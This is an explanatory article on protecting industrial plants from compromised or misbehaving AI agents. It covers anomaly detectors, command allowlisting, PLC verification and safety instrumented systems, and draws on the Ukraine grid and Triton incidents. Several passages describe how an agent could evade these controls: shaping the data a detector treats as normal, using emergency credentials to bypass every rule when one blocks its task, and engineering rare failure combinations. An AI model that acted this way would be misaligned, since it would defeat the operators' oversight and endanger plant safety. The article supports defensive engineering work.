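One such detector is the autoencoder that Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained on SWaT. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into an internal code and then tries to reproduce the input from that code. The researchers first removed the timestamps and seven signals that never changed, which left 44. They rescaled each signal so that its lowest value in the training data became 0 and its highest became 1. Then they trained the network on normal records, adjusting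 it to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

score = average over all signals of (actual value − reconstructed value)²

The network learns to reproduce combinations of readings that occur in normal operation and tends to reproduce others less accurately. For example, a network might monitor two signals, the inlet valve (1 for open, 0 for closed) and the flow behind it. If a normal record has an open valve and a flow of 0.90, and the network returns 0.98 and 0.88, the score is 0.0004. If the valve signal is 0 but the flow is still 0.90, which never happened in training, the network might return values between the patterns it was trained on, such as 0.6 and 0.5. The score then rises to 0.26, without anyone having to write a rule that a closed valve stops the flow.

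Other detectors forecast instead of reconstructing, predicting the next readings from the last few. Their score is a residual like the one physics-based detectors use, but the model comes entirely from data.

The last step is to choose the score that triggers the alarm. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses the 99th percentile of the scores on a validation set. Ozbek and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a sample with labelled attacks, which few real plants would have. On the remaining data, their autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.867, and a version that reads 30 time steps together reached 0.881. Both missed about a fifth of what they should have flagged.

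### The same detector can score 0.23 or 0.88

Scores like these are hard to compare. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that reconstructs readings from a few linear combinations of the signals, has an F1 of 0.23 on SWaT in the comparison by Woo and colleagues, which took some of its results from earlier papers. Ozbek and colleagues measured 0.81, and the 2021 survey reports 0.88 for one version. The method is much the same each time, but the studies differ in how they prepare the data, divide it into training and test sets, and choose the threshold. Ozbek and colleagues, for instance, divided most of their data at random, so readings taken moments apart could end up in both the training and test sets, which probably made the test easier. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* compared several neural networks, and the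 best reached only 0.509 on SWaT, although others were almost perfect on some datasets of network traffic.

A scoring rule called point adjustment can make a far larger difference. If the detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule by arguing that operators care whether a detector detected an event at all, and care little how often its score crossed the threshold. This is reasonable up to a point, but a long attack gives even a useless detector many chances to raise the single alarm that earns credit for the whole attack.

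Suppose attacks take up 12% of a recording, as in SWaT, and each lasts ten minutes. A detector that ignores the plant data and raises an alarm in a random 1% of seconds has a 99.8% chance of hitting any given attack. Point adjustment counts every second of an attack as detected after a single hit, so the detector's recall is 99.8%. Its false alarms fall in only 1% of the normal seconds, so its precision is 93% and its F1 is 0.96. Without point adjustment, its F1 is 0.02. Shi and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2022) for the finding that point adjustment inflates results and distorts comparisons, and do not use it. *PhaseNet++* does not use it either.

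The unadjusted score, by contrast, can be near zero for a detector that flagged most attacks, because the score is higher when alarms last as long as the attack.

### Range checks against neural networks

Wolsing and colleagues asked whether detectors needed to be complicated at all. They built four checks that each look at one signal at a time. The first checks whether a value is outside the range in the training data, and the second whether it changes faster than it did there. The third measures how long a signal stays constant. The fourth counts how often each value occurs within a fixed period. To allow for noise, every check extends the trained range by half its width in both directions:

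upper limit = max + (max − min) / 2

lower limit = min − (max − min) / 2

The table compares these checks on SWaT with two complex detectors that the researchers ran themselves. Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that forecasts sensor readings, and PASAD looks for recurring patterns in the readings of single sensors.

| Detector | Attacks found, of 36 | False alarms | F1 without point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
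| Range | 23 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Rate of change | 25 | 64 | 0.01 |
| Time constant | 14 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Count of values | 13 | 0 | 0.78 |
| All four checks together | 27 | 23 | 0.78 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 26 | 37 | 0.17 |
| PASAD | 16 | 14 | 0.45 |

The rate-of-change check found more attacks than any other single check, but its F1 is 0.01 because its alarm sounds only during the jump in value.

Twelve complex detectors from earlier papers had found between 13 and 32 attacks, 25 on average, and only four of them beat the combined checks. On HAI the checks found 86% of attacks, while Seq2SeqNN and PASAD each found 4%. On WADI the checks found 64%. However, the researchers left out seven SWaT signals that no longer followed their training pattern during the test. Many other researchers do the same, but operators of a working plant could not know in advance which signals to leave out. *Comparison of industrial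 control system anomaly detection methods* (2024) found that simple methods also did very well on a model of an industrial autoclave.

The results depend as much on the attacks as on the detectors. Many SWaT attacks push a reading far outside its usual range or freeze it, and a detector that finds these may still miss a subtly harmful command.

Still, a range check has an advantage over the residual for the tank, because it works whether or not the plant responded as commanded. If the level varied between 0.5 m and 0.8 m during training, the extended upper limit is 0.95 m. An agent that raised the setpoint to 1.0 m would set off the alarm when the level passed 0.95 m. If the agent opened the inlet and stopped the pump, the alarm would sound after five minutes, five minutes before the tank overflowed.

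### Attacks that were not in the training data

Some detectors are trained on labelled attacks as well as normal data, and papers have reported detection rates above 99% for them. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) suspected that these detectors mostly recognised attacks they had already been trained on. They tested a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on a dataset of 274,628 network messages from a small gas pipeline system. The dataset contains 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data, retrained each detector and measured how much of the missing category it still caught.

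When the researchers removed a whole category of attack from the training data, the random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% for false commands that change parameters, and the neural network's fell from 90.3% to 6.3% for false commands that switch a device's state. Two of the detectors still caught almost all of one other category. The researchers also removed single attack types, including three very similar attacks that inject random pressure readings. All three detectors had trouble with the one whose values stay mostly within the normal range. They recognised the other two, which include readings such as zero, without having trained on them.

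These results do not apply directly to detectors trained only on normal data, though Kus and colleagues note that those generally detect less and produce more false alarms. The results are evidence against training a detector on examples of compromised AI agents. Plants have hardly any such examples, and the pipeline results suggest that a detector trained on a few of them would miss kinds it had not seen. The detectors also did worst on two categories of false command, which is relevant because agents send commands.

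### What a false-alarm rate means in a control room

At one test per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores gives a rate of 1%, or 864 a day.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up so much of their data. Suppose a detector catches every second of every attack and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds. On SWaT, where 12% of the test data is under attack, more than 99% of its alarms would be real. In a plant that suffers one ten-minute attack a year, the same detector would raise 600 true alarms and about 31,500 false ones, so only 2% would be real.

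Waiting for several alarms in a row is of limited help because false alarms tend to cluster, as a change in the plant or the weather affects many readings for hours. If false alarms were independent, two in succession would occur only once in a million seconds, or about every twelve days. Not every detector raises so many false alarms. Of the five that Shi and colleagues tested, GeCo, which derives its model of the process automatically from normal operation, flagged 1.3% of normal SWaT readings, compared with about 80% for the other four.

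*DAICS* (2020) describes a neural detector that found 14 of the 15 attacks in WADI and had a better F1 than earlier detectors. But it also produced 226 false alarms, and its designers calculated that someone on duty would have to intervene 5.3 times an hour. Without the mechanism that updated the detector as it ran, there would have been 684 false alarms.

Each alarm also takes time to investigate. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out that a learned detector does not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated, so operators struggle to find the cause.

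### Digital twins with a language model

Several detectors published in 2026 address that difficulty by combining a digital twin with a language model. A full digital twin is a running simulation of the plant, but some of these detectors use much simpler twins.

Woo and colleagues built their twin from rules learned from normal data. For each sensor and each combination of valve and pump positions, it stores the normal ranges of 13 features, such as minimum, maximum and slope. It checks each new stretch of 30 readings against the rules for the current combination. A language model, GPT-5-mini, turns the rules into sentences and explains the alarms. The model decides whether something is wrong only when the rules are inconclusive, for instance because a combination is new.

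One SWaT attack forced the inlet valve open when it should have been closed, and the tank overflowed. The system raised an alarm and named that valve and a pump as the parts to examine. Its F1 on SWaT was 0.89, the best in its comparison. It scored 0.58 on WADI and 0.73 on HAI, and an older neural network without a language model did better on both. Recall on WADI was 43%, so the system missed more than half of what it should have flagged. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), whose detector runs on an ordinary processor, reports a similar drop, from 0.832 on SWaT to 0.615 on WADI.

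*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) reports a much smaller test, on a stretch of 1,400 time steps from SWaT containing four attacks. A digital twin replays the records in 30-second windows. Four hand-written rules cover four kinds of attack, and a language model examines a window only if no rule applies. The system found all four attacks with no false alarms, while a standard statistical detector found one and flagged 273 normal windows.

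However, the researchers had tuned the rules to SWaT and validated them on only those four attacks. Two quite different language models gave identical final results, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the rules. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. About 1,200 of the steps were free of attacks, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise no false alarms in that many steps about 30% of the time. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the system raised alarms in two more places, and the researchers judged both to be real abnormal behaviour.

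The design of Woo and colleagues' approach suggests that it would flag an agent's harmful but permitted commands if they put the valves and pumps in a combination of positions that the plant had never used, even if each position was routine. It also suggests a weakness, because the rules judge each sensor by what usually happens in the current combination. When the inlet is open and the pump is off, the level normally rises, so a rising level counts as normal until it leaves its usual range. A combination that the plant's own agent has often used would also no longer count as new.

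### Who defines normal operation

All of these detectors learn what normal operation looks like from recorded plant data. If an AI agent already runs the plant, that data partly reflects the agent's own actions. None of the evaluations above tested this situation, so what follows is partly inference.

Even an uncompromised agent can weaken a detector trained on its behaviour. Suppose the agent fills the tank to 0.9 m on some nights because electricity is cheap, and engineers then train the range check on data from those weeks. The recorded range is now 0.5 m to 0.9 m, and the extended upper limit is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 m, the level at which the tank overflows. The alarm therefore no longer gives the five minutes' warning it would have given before. Similarly, a check that counts how often each value occurs could catch an agent that wears out the pump by switching it too often, but not if the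 agent was already doing so during the recording.

Some detectors are very sensitive to attack records in their training data. Ozbek and colleagues added such records to the normal SWaT data, as might happen if somebody mislabelled an archive, and retrained eleven detectors. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records reduced the F1 of the best detector, the autoencoder that reads 30 steps together, from 0.88 to 0.44. Three detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from about 0.85 or more to between 0.3 and 0.4. Four simpler ones, including PCA, never lost more than 0.07 in any test, though they had started lower. A detector's score after training on clean data was therefore a poor guide to its score after training on contaminated data.

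Most of what an agent does is presumably harmless, whereas the added records all came from attacks. But the agent's behaviour could shape every record in the recording, not just 1% of them.

Using only records from before the agent arrived avoids the problem at first. As the plant changes, however, the old records fit it less well and false alarms increase, so operators have to update them. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of updating on the probability that a detector scores a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment (0.5 is chance). On WADI, where the old records no longer fitted, regular updates raised this probability by 0.20 to 0.34 for three detectors. On SWaT, where the old records still fitted well, updating lowered it from 0.887 to 0.518 for GeCo.

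One reason is that a SWaT attack lasted ten hours and the updates used the previous twelve hours of data, so the attack became part of what the detector treated as normal. The researchers paused updates while alarms were frequent, but this did not always prevent the problem. An agent may keep changing how a plant runs for months, and if the changes are gradual, they may not trigger enough alarms to pause the updates.

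Updating the reference only when a check shows that it no longer fits gave the best average in the study, 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. But the check only detects that the plant's behaviour has changed, so somebody who knows the process has to decide whether the change is welcome. It would make sense for a person to approve each new reference, and for the plant to store the recordings where the agent cannot alter them. Ozbek and colleagues also call for controls on the integrity of training data.

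Simple detectors make such a review easier. Wolsing and colleagues note that an expert can adjust one of their trained checks by hand, which they consider impossible with complex models. A range check's limit is a single number, so an engineer who finds it set to 1.1 m can change it back to 0.95 m, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights that it now accepts a full tank as normal.

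## Limiting which commands a controller accepts, after the attacks on Ukraine's grid

Detectors raise alarms, but somebody still has to react before the damage is done. Alternatively, the network or the controller can refuse a harmful command. Two power cuts in Ukraine, in December 2015 and December 2016, showed the need for this. In both, attackers opened circuit breakers with commands that the equipment accepted as valid.

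### Two power cuts caused by valid commands

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, several people operated the breakers remotely, using ordinary administration tools or the control system's own software. The companies believed that the intruders had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. The companies' networks also contained BlackEnergy malware, but the investigators could not establish whether it played a part in the outage. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, rated the impact as low on a national scale because the outage lasted only a few hours and affected a small part of the country.

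Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation owned by the grid operator Ukrenergo lost power. Slowik (2018) reports that the company switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes. Course notes from LMU put the loss at about 200 megawatts for an hour. This time malware, known as CrashOverride or Industroyer, sent the commands. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, estimated that using this malware to attack several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, not weeks. The US government later attributed both attacks to the Russian state.

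CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) explains that the malware used the control system's legitimate functions and exploited common industrial protocols that do not authenticate commands. CISA advised operators to make field devices verify a command before acting on it. Where a device is too old to do this, a firewall that can parse industrial protocols can check commands instead.

Authentication would have obstructed the 2016 malware but done less against the 2015 intruders, who probably had valid credentials. A compromised AI agent also has valid credentials, and scanning for malware does not help when the operator installed the agent on purpose, so the remaining option is to check the command itself.

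### Five levels of strictness

Command allowlisting rules range from the simplest, which are based only on who is sending the command, to the strictest, which are based on a calculation of what the command would do. The table gives an example rule at each level for the agent that supervises the water tank.

| What the rule checks | Sample rule | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | The agent may contact only the PLCs that run the tank and the acid dosing | Case A (stopping the membrane pump), if another PLC runs that pump |
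| Operation | The agent may read all values, but may write only the level setpoint, valve, tank pump and dosing; it may not change a control program | Case A, even if the membrane pump shares a PLC with the tank |
| Value and rate of change | The level setpoint must be between 0.5 m and 0.8 m and may change by at most 0.1 m an hour | Case B (a setpoint of 1.0 m) |
| State of the process, including recent commands | The inlet may not open when the level is 0.8 m or higher; the tank pump may start at most six times an hour | The pump wear in case D |
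| Predicted effect | Refuse a command if the model predicts a level above 0.9 m within ten minutes, or a pH below 6.5 within an hour | The acid dosing in case D, once the prediction reaches the limit |

None of these rules covers case C (water entering through a closed inlet), because the problem arises after the command has passed every check. That case still needs physics-based detection.

Rules about senders and receivers are the most common, because plants have long divided their networks into segments with firewalls between them. The current official advice is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Zero trust means not trusting a user or device just because it is inside the network, and assuming that a breach has already happened. The agencies call network segmentation one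 of the most effective controls in OT, but warn that administrators can misconfigure it or write rules that are too permissive.

To restrict commands by sender, a controller also has to verify who sent them, and CISA acknowledges that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. It advises adding digital signatures before encryption, because signatures are usually more important than secrecy and less likely to interrupt operations. If the devices cannot handle signatures, gateways at both ends of the connection can wrap the old protocol in a secure tunnel. A compromised agent could still send commands under its own identity, but authentication would keep it from impersonating a machine with wider permissions.

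At the second level, the guide recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. It also recommends multifactor authentication for changes to the control logic of critical systems, and notes that physical access is a common second factor. An AI agent could not supply that factor, so a person would have to be at the equipment before the agent's new program could take effect.

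Limits on values are easy to write and check, and the PLC can enforce them itself by ignoring any setpoint outside the range, but they do not account for circumstances. Rules can also take the state of the process into account, though they may be checked only when a command arrives. Suppose the tank agent opens the inlet at a level of 0.7 m while the pump is off. The sample rule permits this, and with the level rising half a millimetre per second, the tank overflows a little over 13 minutes later unless something closes the valve. To prevent that, the plant must either predict the command's effect before it is carried out or have a device that can intervene afterwards.

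### Predicting the effect of a switching command

For the tank, one equation is enough to make the prediction. A power grid needs many, because when a line opens, its power moves to other lines and may overload them. Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks in Power Grids*, built a system that calculates this for each command. A monitor on the control network reads the command and extracts the breakers that it would open. Another program then solves the equations for the changed grid. One of the two equations for each substation *i* is:

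P_generated(i) − P_used(i) = sum over all neighbours k of V_i·V_k·[G_ik·cos(θ_i − θ_k) + B_ik·sin(θ_i − θ_k)]

The left side is the surplus power at the substation, and the right side is the power that leaves along its lines. *V* is the size of the voltage and θ is its phase angle, while *G* and *B* describe the electrical properties of the line between *i* and *k*. Opening a line changes *G* and *B*, so the program calculates the new voltages and angles and uses them to find the power on every remaining line. If any line would exceed its limit, the system treats the command as malicious.

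The usual way to solve these equations is to start from a guess and improve it in repeated rounds. On a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 nodes, this took about 600 milliseconds. A linear approximation was far faster, but its false-negative rate reached 20% on one of the smaller test grids. The researchers therefore kept the accurate equations but started from the last known state of the grid and limited the number of rounds, which brought the time below 200 milliseconds. Across four simulated grids, the false-positive rate was at most 0.78% and the false-negative rate averaged 0.01%.

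These error rates compare the shortened calculation with the full one, so they do not measure how well either would match a real grid. The method covers only the steady state the grid settles into, not the swings before it settles. It also depends on correct measurements, so the design includes a second set of monitors that read the sensors directly at the substations.

Lin and colleagues chose to reverse harmful commands because delaying every command until it had been checked would have meant intercepting all normal operations. Protective relays already reclose a breaker automatically after a brief fault, such as a lightning strike, and the researchers proposed using the same mechanism when the check finds a command harmful. A relay takes up to 167 milliseconds to carry out a command and then waits 500 milliseconds before it recloses the breaker, so the check has up to 667 milliseconds.

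Reversing a command works well for a breaker, which can close again with little harm done. It would work poorly for a chemical batch that one wrong ingredient can ruin. But many such processes are slow, which leaves more time to finish the calculation before delivering the command. A delay of 200 milliseconds would make no difference to the tank, which takes minutes to overflow.

The calculation does not depend on who sent the command, so it should work as well for an AI agent as for an intruder. It also covers combinations of commands if the program evaluates them together. For example, three lines may each be safe to open alone, while opening all three overloads a fourth.

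### Rules about sequences

A rule that applies to each command separately cannot detect harm caused by repetition. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) addressed this with rules that cover behaviour over time. They placed a separate device, an enforcer, between each PLC and the equipment it controls. In every cycle, the enforcer checks the PLC's commands against the rule. It can let a command through, suppress it, or insert one that the PLC should have sent. The researchers proved that their enforcers prevent behaviour that violates the rule and leave permitted behaviour unchanged.

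The design was tested on a simulated version of SWaT, the water treatment testbed, with three PLCs and an enforcer for each. The PLCs were then infected with five pieces of malware meant to overflow tanks, wear out a valve or run a pump dry. With suitable rules, the enforcers prevented the damage in all five cases.

The first set of rules, however, did not require a PLC to honour another PLC's requests to close a valve. One PLC ignored these requests, and a tank overflowed even though every enforcer was working as designed. The researchers added the missing rule, and from then on the enforcer inserted the command when the PLC failed to send it. The proof guarantees that the plant will follow the rules, but people still have to check whether the rules are adequate.

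Two of the five attacks closely resemble the pump wear in case D. They opened and closed a valve rapidly, and in the first, the researchers noted that the water level stayed within its normal range. The rule against this allowed the valve to open or close in any ten-second period, but not both. In one of these attacks, the infected PLC did not control the valve but sent requests to a healthy PLC, which acted on them. The enforcer on the healthy PLC was enough to protect the valve. An AI agent that supervises a healthy PLC is in much the same position as the infected PLC, so the same rule would probably restrain it.

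The enforcers added a negligible delay, since they ran at a million steps a second and the PLCs at no more than a thousand. Rules that cover longer periods are harder to enforce because they take up more of the enforcer's chip. A rule that covered 1,000 PLC cycles used 5% of the chip, and one that covered 10,000 used 13%. Wear on a pump builds up over hours or months, and an hour contains 360,000 ten-millisecond cycles. A simple counter of pump starts would probably be more practical for limits on that scale.

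*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) extends enforcement to rules that combine discrete events with continuously changing quantities, such as a water level. The enforcer it describes can delay an output as well as suppress or insert one.

### Commands that arrive too late

Checks on the state of the process depend on the checking device having up-to-date information. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, built on a language model, that decides to restart a stopped conveyor. The model takes about a second to produce the command, which may then wait for an operator's confirmation. If somebody pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command will still be correctly formed when it arrives, but restarting the conveyor will no longer be safe.

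In this design, each command includes its period of validity and its assumptions about the plant, and the operator can add further conditions. A program checks all of these again just before it releases the command. The program handled 148 to 168 commands a second on one core of a small embedded computer.

The experiments, on software controllers and both emulated and physical equipment, showed that the location of the last check was decisive. When the program checked a copy of the plant's state, it always missed some pauses, because the copy lagged behind the controller. A check inside the controller's own cycle closed this gap for the information that the controller holds. The researchers tested two such checks. One was an ordinary interlock, a condition in the PLC's program that blocks a command. In the other, each command named the version of the state it was based on, and the controller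 carried it out only if that version was still current. The second method also refused a command if somebody had paused and restarted the line since that version.

The program checks only the listed conditions, so D'Agati and colleagues do not present the design as a guarantee of physical safety. A compromised agent might list too few conditions or the wrong ones, so protection against it depends on the conditions that the operator adds. The design also solves the more common problem of an agent that is honest but slow.

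### Checking control programs before they run

Limits inside a PLC's program offer little protection if the agent can replace that program. This is a practical concern now that Siemens sells an agent that builds control modules. One solution is to check each new program against safety rules before the PLC accepts it. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) proposes doing this with a small computer on the cable between the plant network and the PLC, which intercepts every program sent to the PLC.

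The verifier first groups all inputs that lead to the same kind of output, a technique called symbolic execution, because trying every possible input would take too long. Even a single comparison with a 32-bit number gives about four billion cases. The verifier then builds a graph of the states the program can reach over repeated cycles and searches the graph for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it blocks the program and gives the operators an example of how the violation would occur.

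The researchers tested the verifier on six programs, including ones for a traffic light, an assembly line, a package sorter and a railway interlocking. A typical rule was that the lights for crossing directions must never be green together. They altered the traffic-light program to run correctly through one full sequence and then turn both lights green. The verifier found the violation and produced an example that could be used to trace the faulty line of code. Checks took under three minutes on average and under six at worst.

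The time depends on how many steps ahead the verifier looks. For the traffic light, building the graph took about a minute for ten steps and 17 minutes for fourteen. A program can therefore be too long to check completely, and the researchers suggest that a plant could reject such programs. They also say the verifier cannot protect against forged sensor readings, compromised PLC firmware, or an insider with physical access to the plant floor.

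*Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code* points out that the same events in the same valid order may be safe or unsafe depending on the intervals between them. For instance, a robot arm that moves after a conveyor has been told to stop may still hit a part if the belt needs another second to come to rest. The paper's method therefore generates event sequences with realistic timings and tests the program on them.

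Other researchers run the program in a simulated plant. *PLCWorld* (2026) does this for control programs written by language models. It records the commands and the state of the plant in every cycle, and it checks separately for task completion and safety violations. This is useful because a program can complete its task and still violate a safety rule. Simulation covers only the situations that somebody chooses to run, whereas the 2014 verifier covers all inputs up to its limit on steps.

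### The cost of strict rules

Stricter rules take more work to write and maintain. CISA advises that changes to zero-trust policies go through the same formal review as other changes to a plant, with engineers, operators, and safety and maintenance staff taking part. It also notes that reading individual instructions or predicting their effect on the process requires a sophisticated understanding of the plant.

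Rules need less updating if they describe the equipment instead of the way people currently use it. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that safety rules change far less often than control programs, because they need updating only when the physical requirements of the machinery change. For example, a tank that overflows at 1.1 m has the same limit whatever strategy the agent adopts.

A more serious objection is that wrongly blocking a command can be dangerous. Suppose the tank agent, or a person, has already started the pump six times in an hour when a surge brings the level to 1.0 m. The sample rule would refuse the seventh start, which is needed to prevent an overflow. An engineer could add an exception for levels above 0.9 m, but has to think of it beforehand.

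The sample rule about predicted levels has a similar fault. If the agent starts filling the tank when the level is 0.65 m and the pump is off, the model predicts 0.95 m after ten minutes, so the rule refuses the command, even though the PLC would have closed the inlet at 0.8 m. The prediction has to include what the rest of the control system will do, or the rule will block routine work.

Published tests confirm that badly scoped rules block too much. D'Agati and colleagues tested one arrangement in which any change in the plant's state invalidated the commands in transit. In the worst case, unrelated updates caused it to refuse every valid command. Tying each command only to the information it relied on largely solved this. Wrong blocks create work for operators even when they are rare. In Lin and colleagues' design, an operator whose command is wrongly reversed has to switch off the detection,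 resend the command and switch the detection back on.

CISA therefore tells operators to define carefully what a control may block, and calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It suggests emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave detailed records. McLaughlin and colleagues propose giving their verifier a physical bypass switch in the plant, similar to an emergency stop button.

With an AI agent in the plant, this emergency access is safer through a switch on the wall, which the agent cannot reach, than through an account. An agent that can reach the account's credentials could use them to bypass every rule described here, and it might do so without malice, simply because a rule blocked its task. The rules themselves also need to be out of the agent's reach. McLaughlin and colleagues would let only a person on site change them, with a special programming device, and Lanotte and colleagues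 rule out any change to an enforcer while it is running.

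## Triton and the systems that shut a plant down

A safety instrumented system (SIS) measures the process with its own sensors and shuts the equipment down, or "trips" it, if a reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the cause. Because the SIS does not judge commands, these limits should work against a compromised AI agent too. But in 2017 intruders put malware into the SIS of a Saudi refinery, so engineers also have to ask who can reach the SIS.

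### Sensor, logic and final element

An SIS carries out one or more safety functions, each guarding against a particular hazard. According to a glossary by the manufacturer PR electronics, a safety function typically consists of sensors, a logic solver that determines whether action is needed, and a final element, such as a valve, that acts on the process.

The logic solver is often a safety controller, a special type of PLC. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that manufacturers build these controllers to stricter standards than ordinary PLCs, with duplicate components and memory that corrects its own errors. A safety controller might stop a turbine or cut off the gas to a heater, usually in a way that prevents the normal control system from keeping the process running. Many safety controllers move their outputs to a safe position if their processors fail.

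Suppose the water tank had a small SIS: a float switch at 1.0 m, a relay, and a second inlet valve upstream of the one the agent operates. The level is 0.8 m when the agent opens its valve and stops the pump. The water rises half a millimetre per second and reaches the switch after 400 seconds, and the SIS then closes the second valve. That valve has another 200 seconds to close before the tank overflows. The agent can keep commanding its own valve to open, but no water will reach the tank.

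The same switch would deal with case C, in which water enters through a valve that the screen shows as closed, because the SIS does not use the screen's readings. The SIS needs its own sensor because one shared with the PLC could, if stuck at 0.7 m, make the PLC overfill the tank and also prevent the trip.

Sensors in an SIS can fail too, so engineers often install three and trip the plant when two of them agree. If each sensor has a 2% chance of missing a high level, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is:

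3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That is about a seventeenth of the risk with a single sensor. Voting also reduces needless trips, because one faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant on its own.

The refinery's Triconex safety controllers also used voting internally. Three processor modules in each controller run the same program, and if one produces a different result from the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This protects against a random fault in one module but not against a mistake in the program, since all three modules would produce the same wrong result.

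### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety equipment in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, rate safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the rating depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function will not work when needed. The table is based on one by the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. The standards also define a SIL 4.

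| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | At most 1 in 1,000 demands |

A demand is an occasion on which the process becomes dangerous and the safety function has to act. The expected number of accidents follows from a multiplication:

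hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a dangerous demand occurs once in ten years and the safety function's probability of failure is 0.01, hazardous events occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Engineers usually work backwards from a tolerable accident frequency, dividing it by the estimated frequency of demands to find how reliable the safety function must be.

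Most plants have other protection too. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails. If the tank also has an alarm, and operators fail to respond in time to one alarm in ten, the expected frequency falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

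### When an agent causes the demands

The demand rate in this calculation comes from experience with faults, such as how often a valve sticks. An AI agent that pushed the process to its limit every week would raise the rate from 0.1 to 52 a year. Multiplying 52 by 0.01 gives about one accident every two years, but that estimate would also be wrong, because of where the 0.01 comes from.

An SIS rarely has to act, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests it. Suppose such faults develop at a rate of 0.02 a year and engineers test the system annually. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the SIS is out of order at a random moment is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With one demand on the SIS every ten years, the annual test will almost always reveal a fault before the SIS is needed, and the accident rate is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years.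 With a demand every week, nearly every hidden fault will lead to an accident before the next test, so the accident rate is close to the fault rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years.

For this reason, the standards treat frequent demands as a separate mode of operation. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that in this mode, engineers rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, which they take as equal to the rate of hazardous events.

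An accident rate twenty times higher than planned is serious, but the accidents are still rare, and somebody would surely investigate weekly trips long before 50 years had passed. The assumption that failures are random matters more. Suppose an engineer has chosen a valve that cannot close against the pipe's full flow. However reliable the valve is otherwise, it will fail every time it has to do this. Ordinary faults may never create that situation, but an agent could create it repeatedly, and a malicious agent could also choose when.

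An agent can also cause combinations of events that would rarely happen by chance. Wright and colleagues note that safety studies often discard scenarios that need several independent events, because these are so improbable. If a tank's inlet valve sticks open once in ten years, its pump fails once in ten years, and each fault lasts a day, the two will overlap about once in 18,000 years, but an agent can produce the same combination with two routine commands.

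*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on cyber-informed engineering, points out that probabilistic safety assessments take equipment failure or human error as the event that sets off a hazard. An AI agent's deliberate command is neither, and nobody has a record of such commands from which to estimate how often they occur.

### The refinery that tripped twice

These calculations also assume that the safety controller runs the program its engineers gave it. That assumption failed at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports, found that intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached the computers used to program the safety controllers.

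On 2 June the intruders accidentally tripped one controller, which stopped the refinery. Engineers concluded that the cause was mechanical and restarted the plant after seven days. The intruders kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down again, this time for ten days. Investigators then found the malware now known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a ten-day refinery shutdown.

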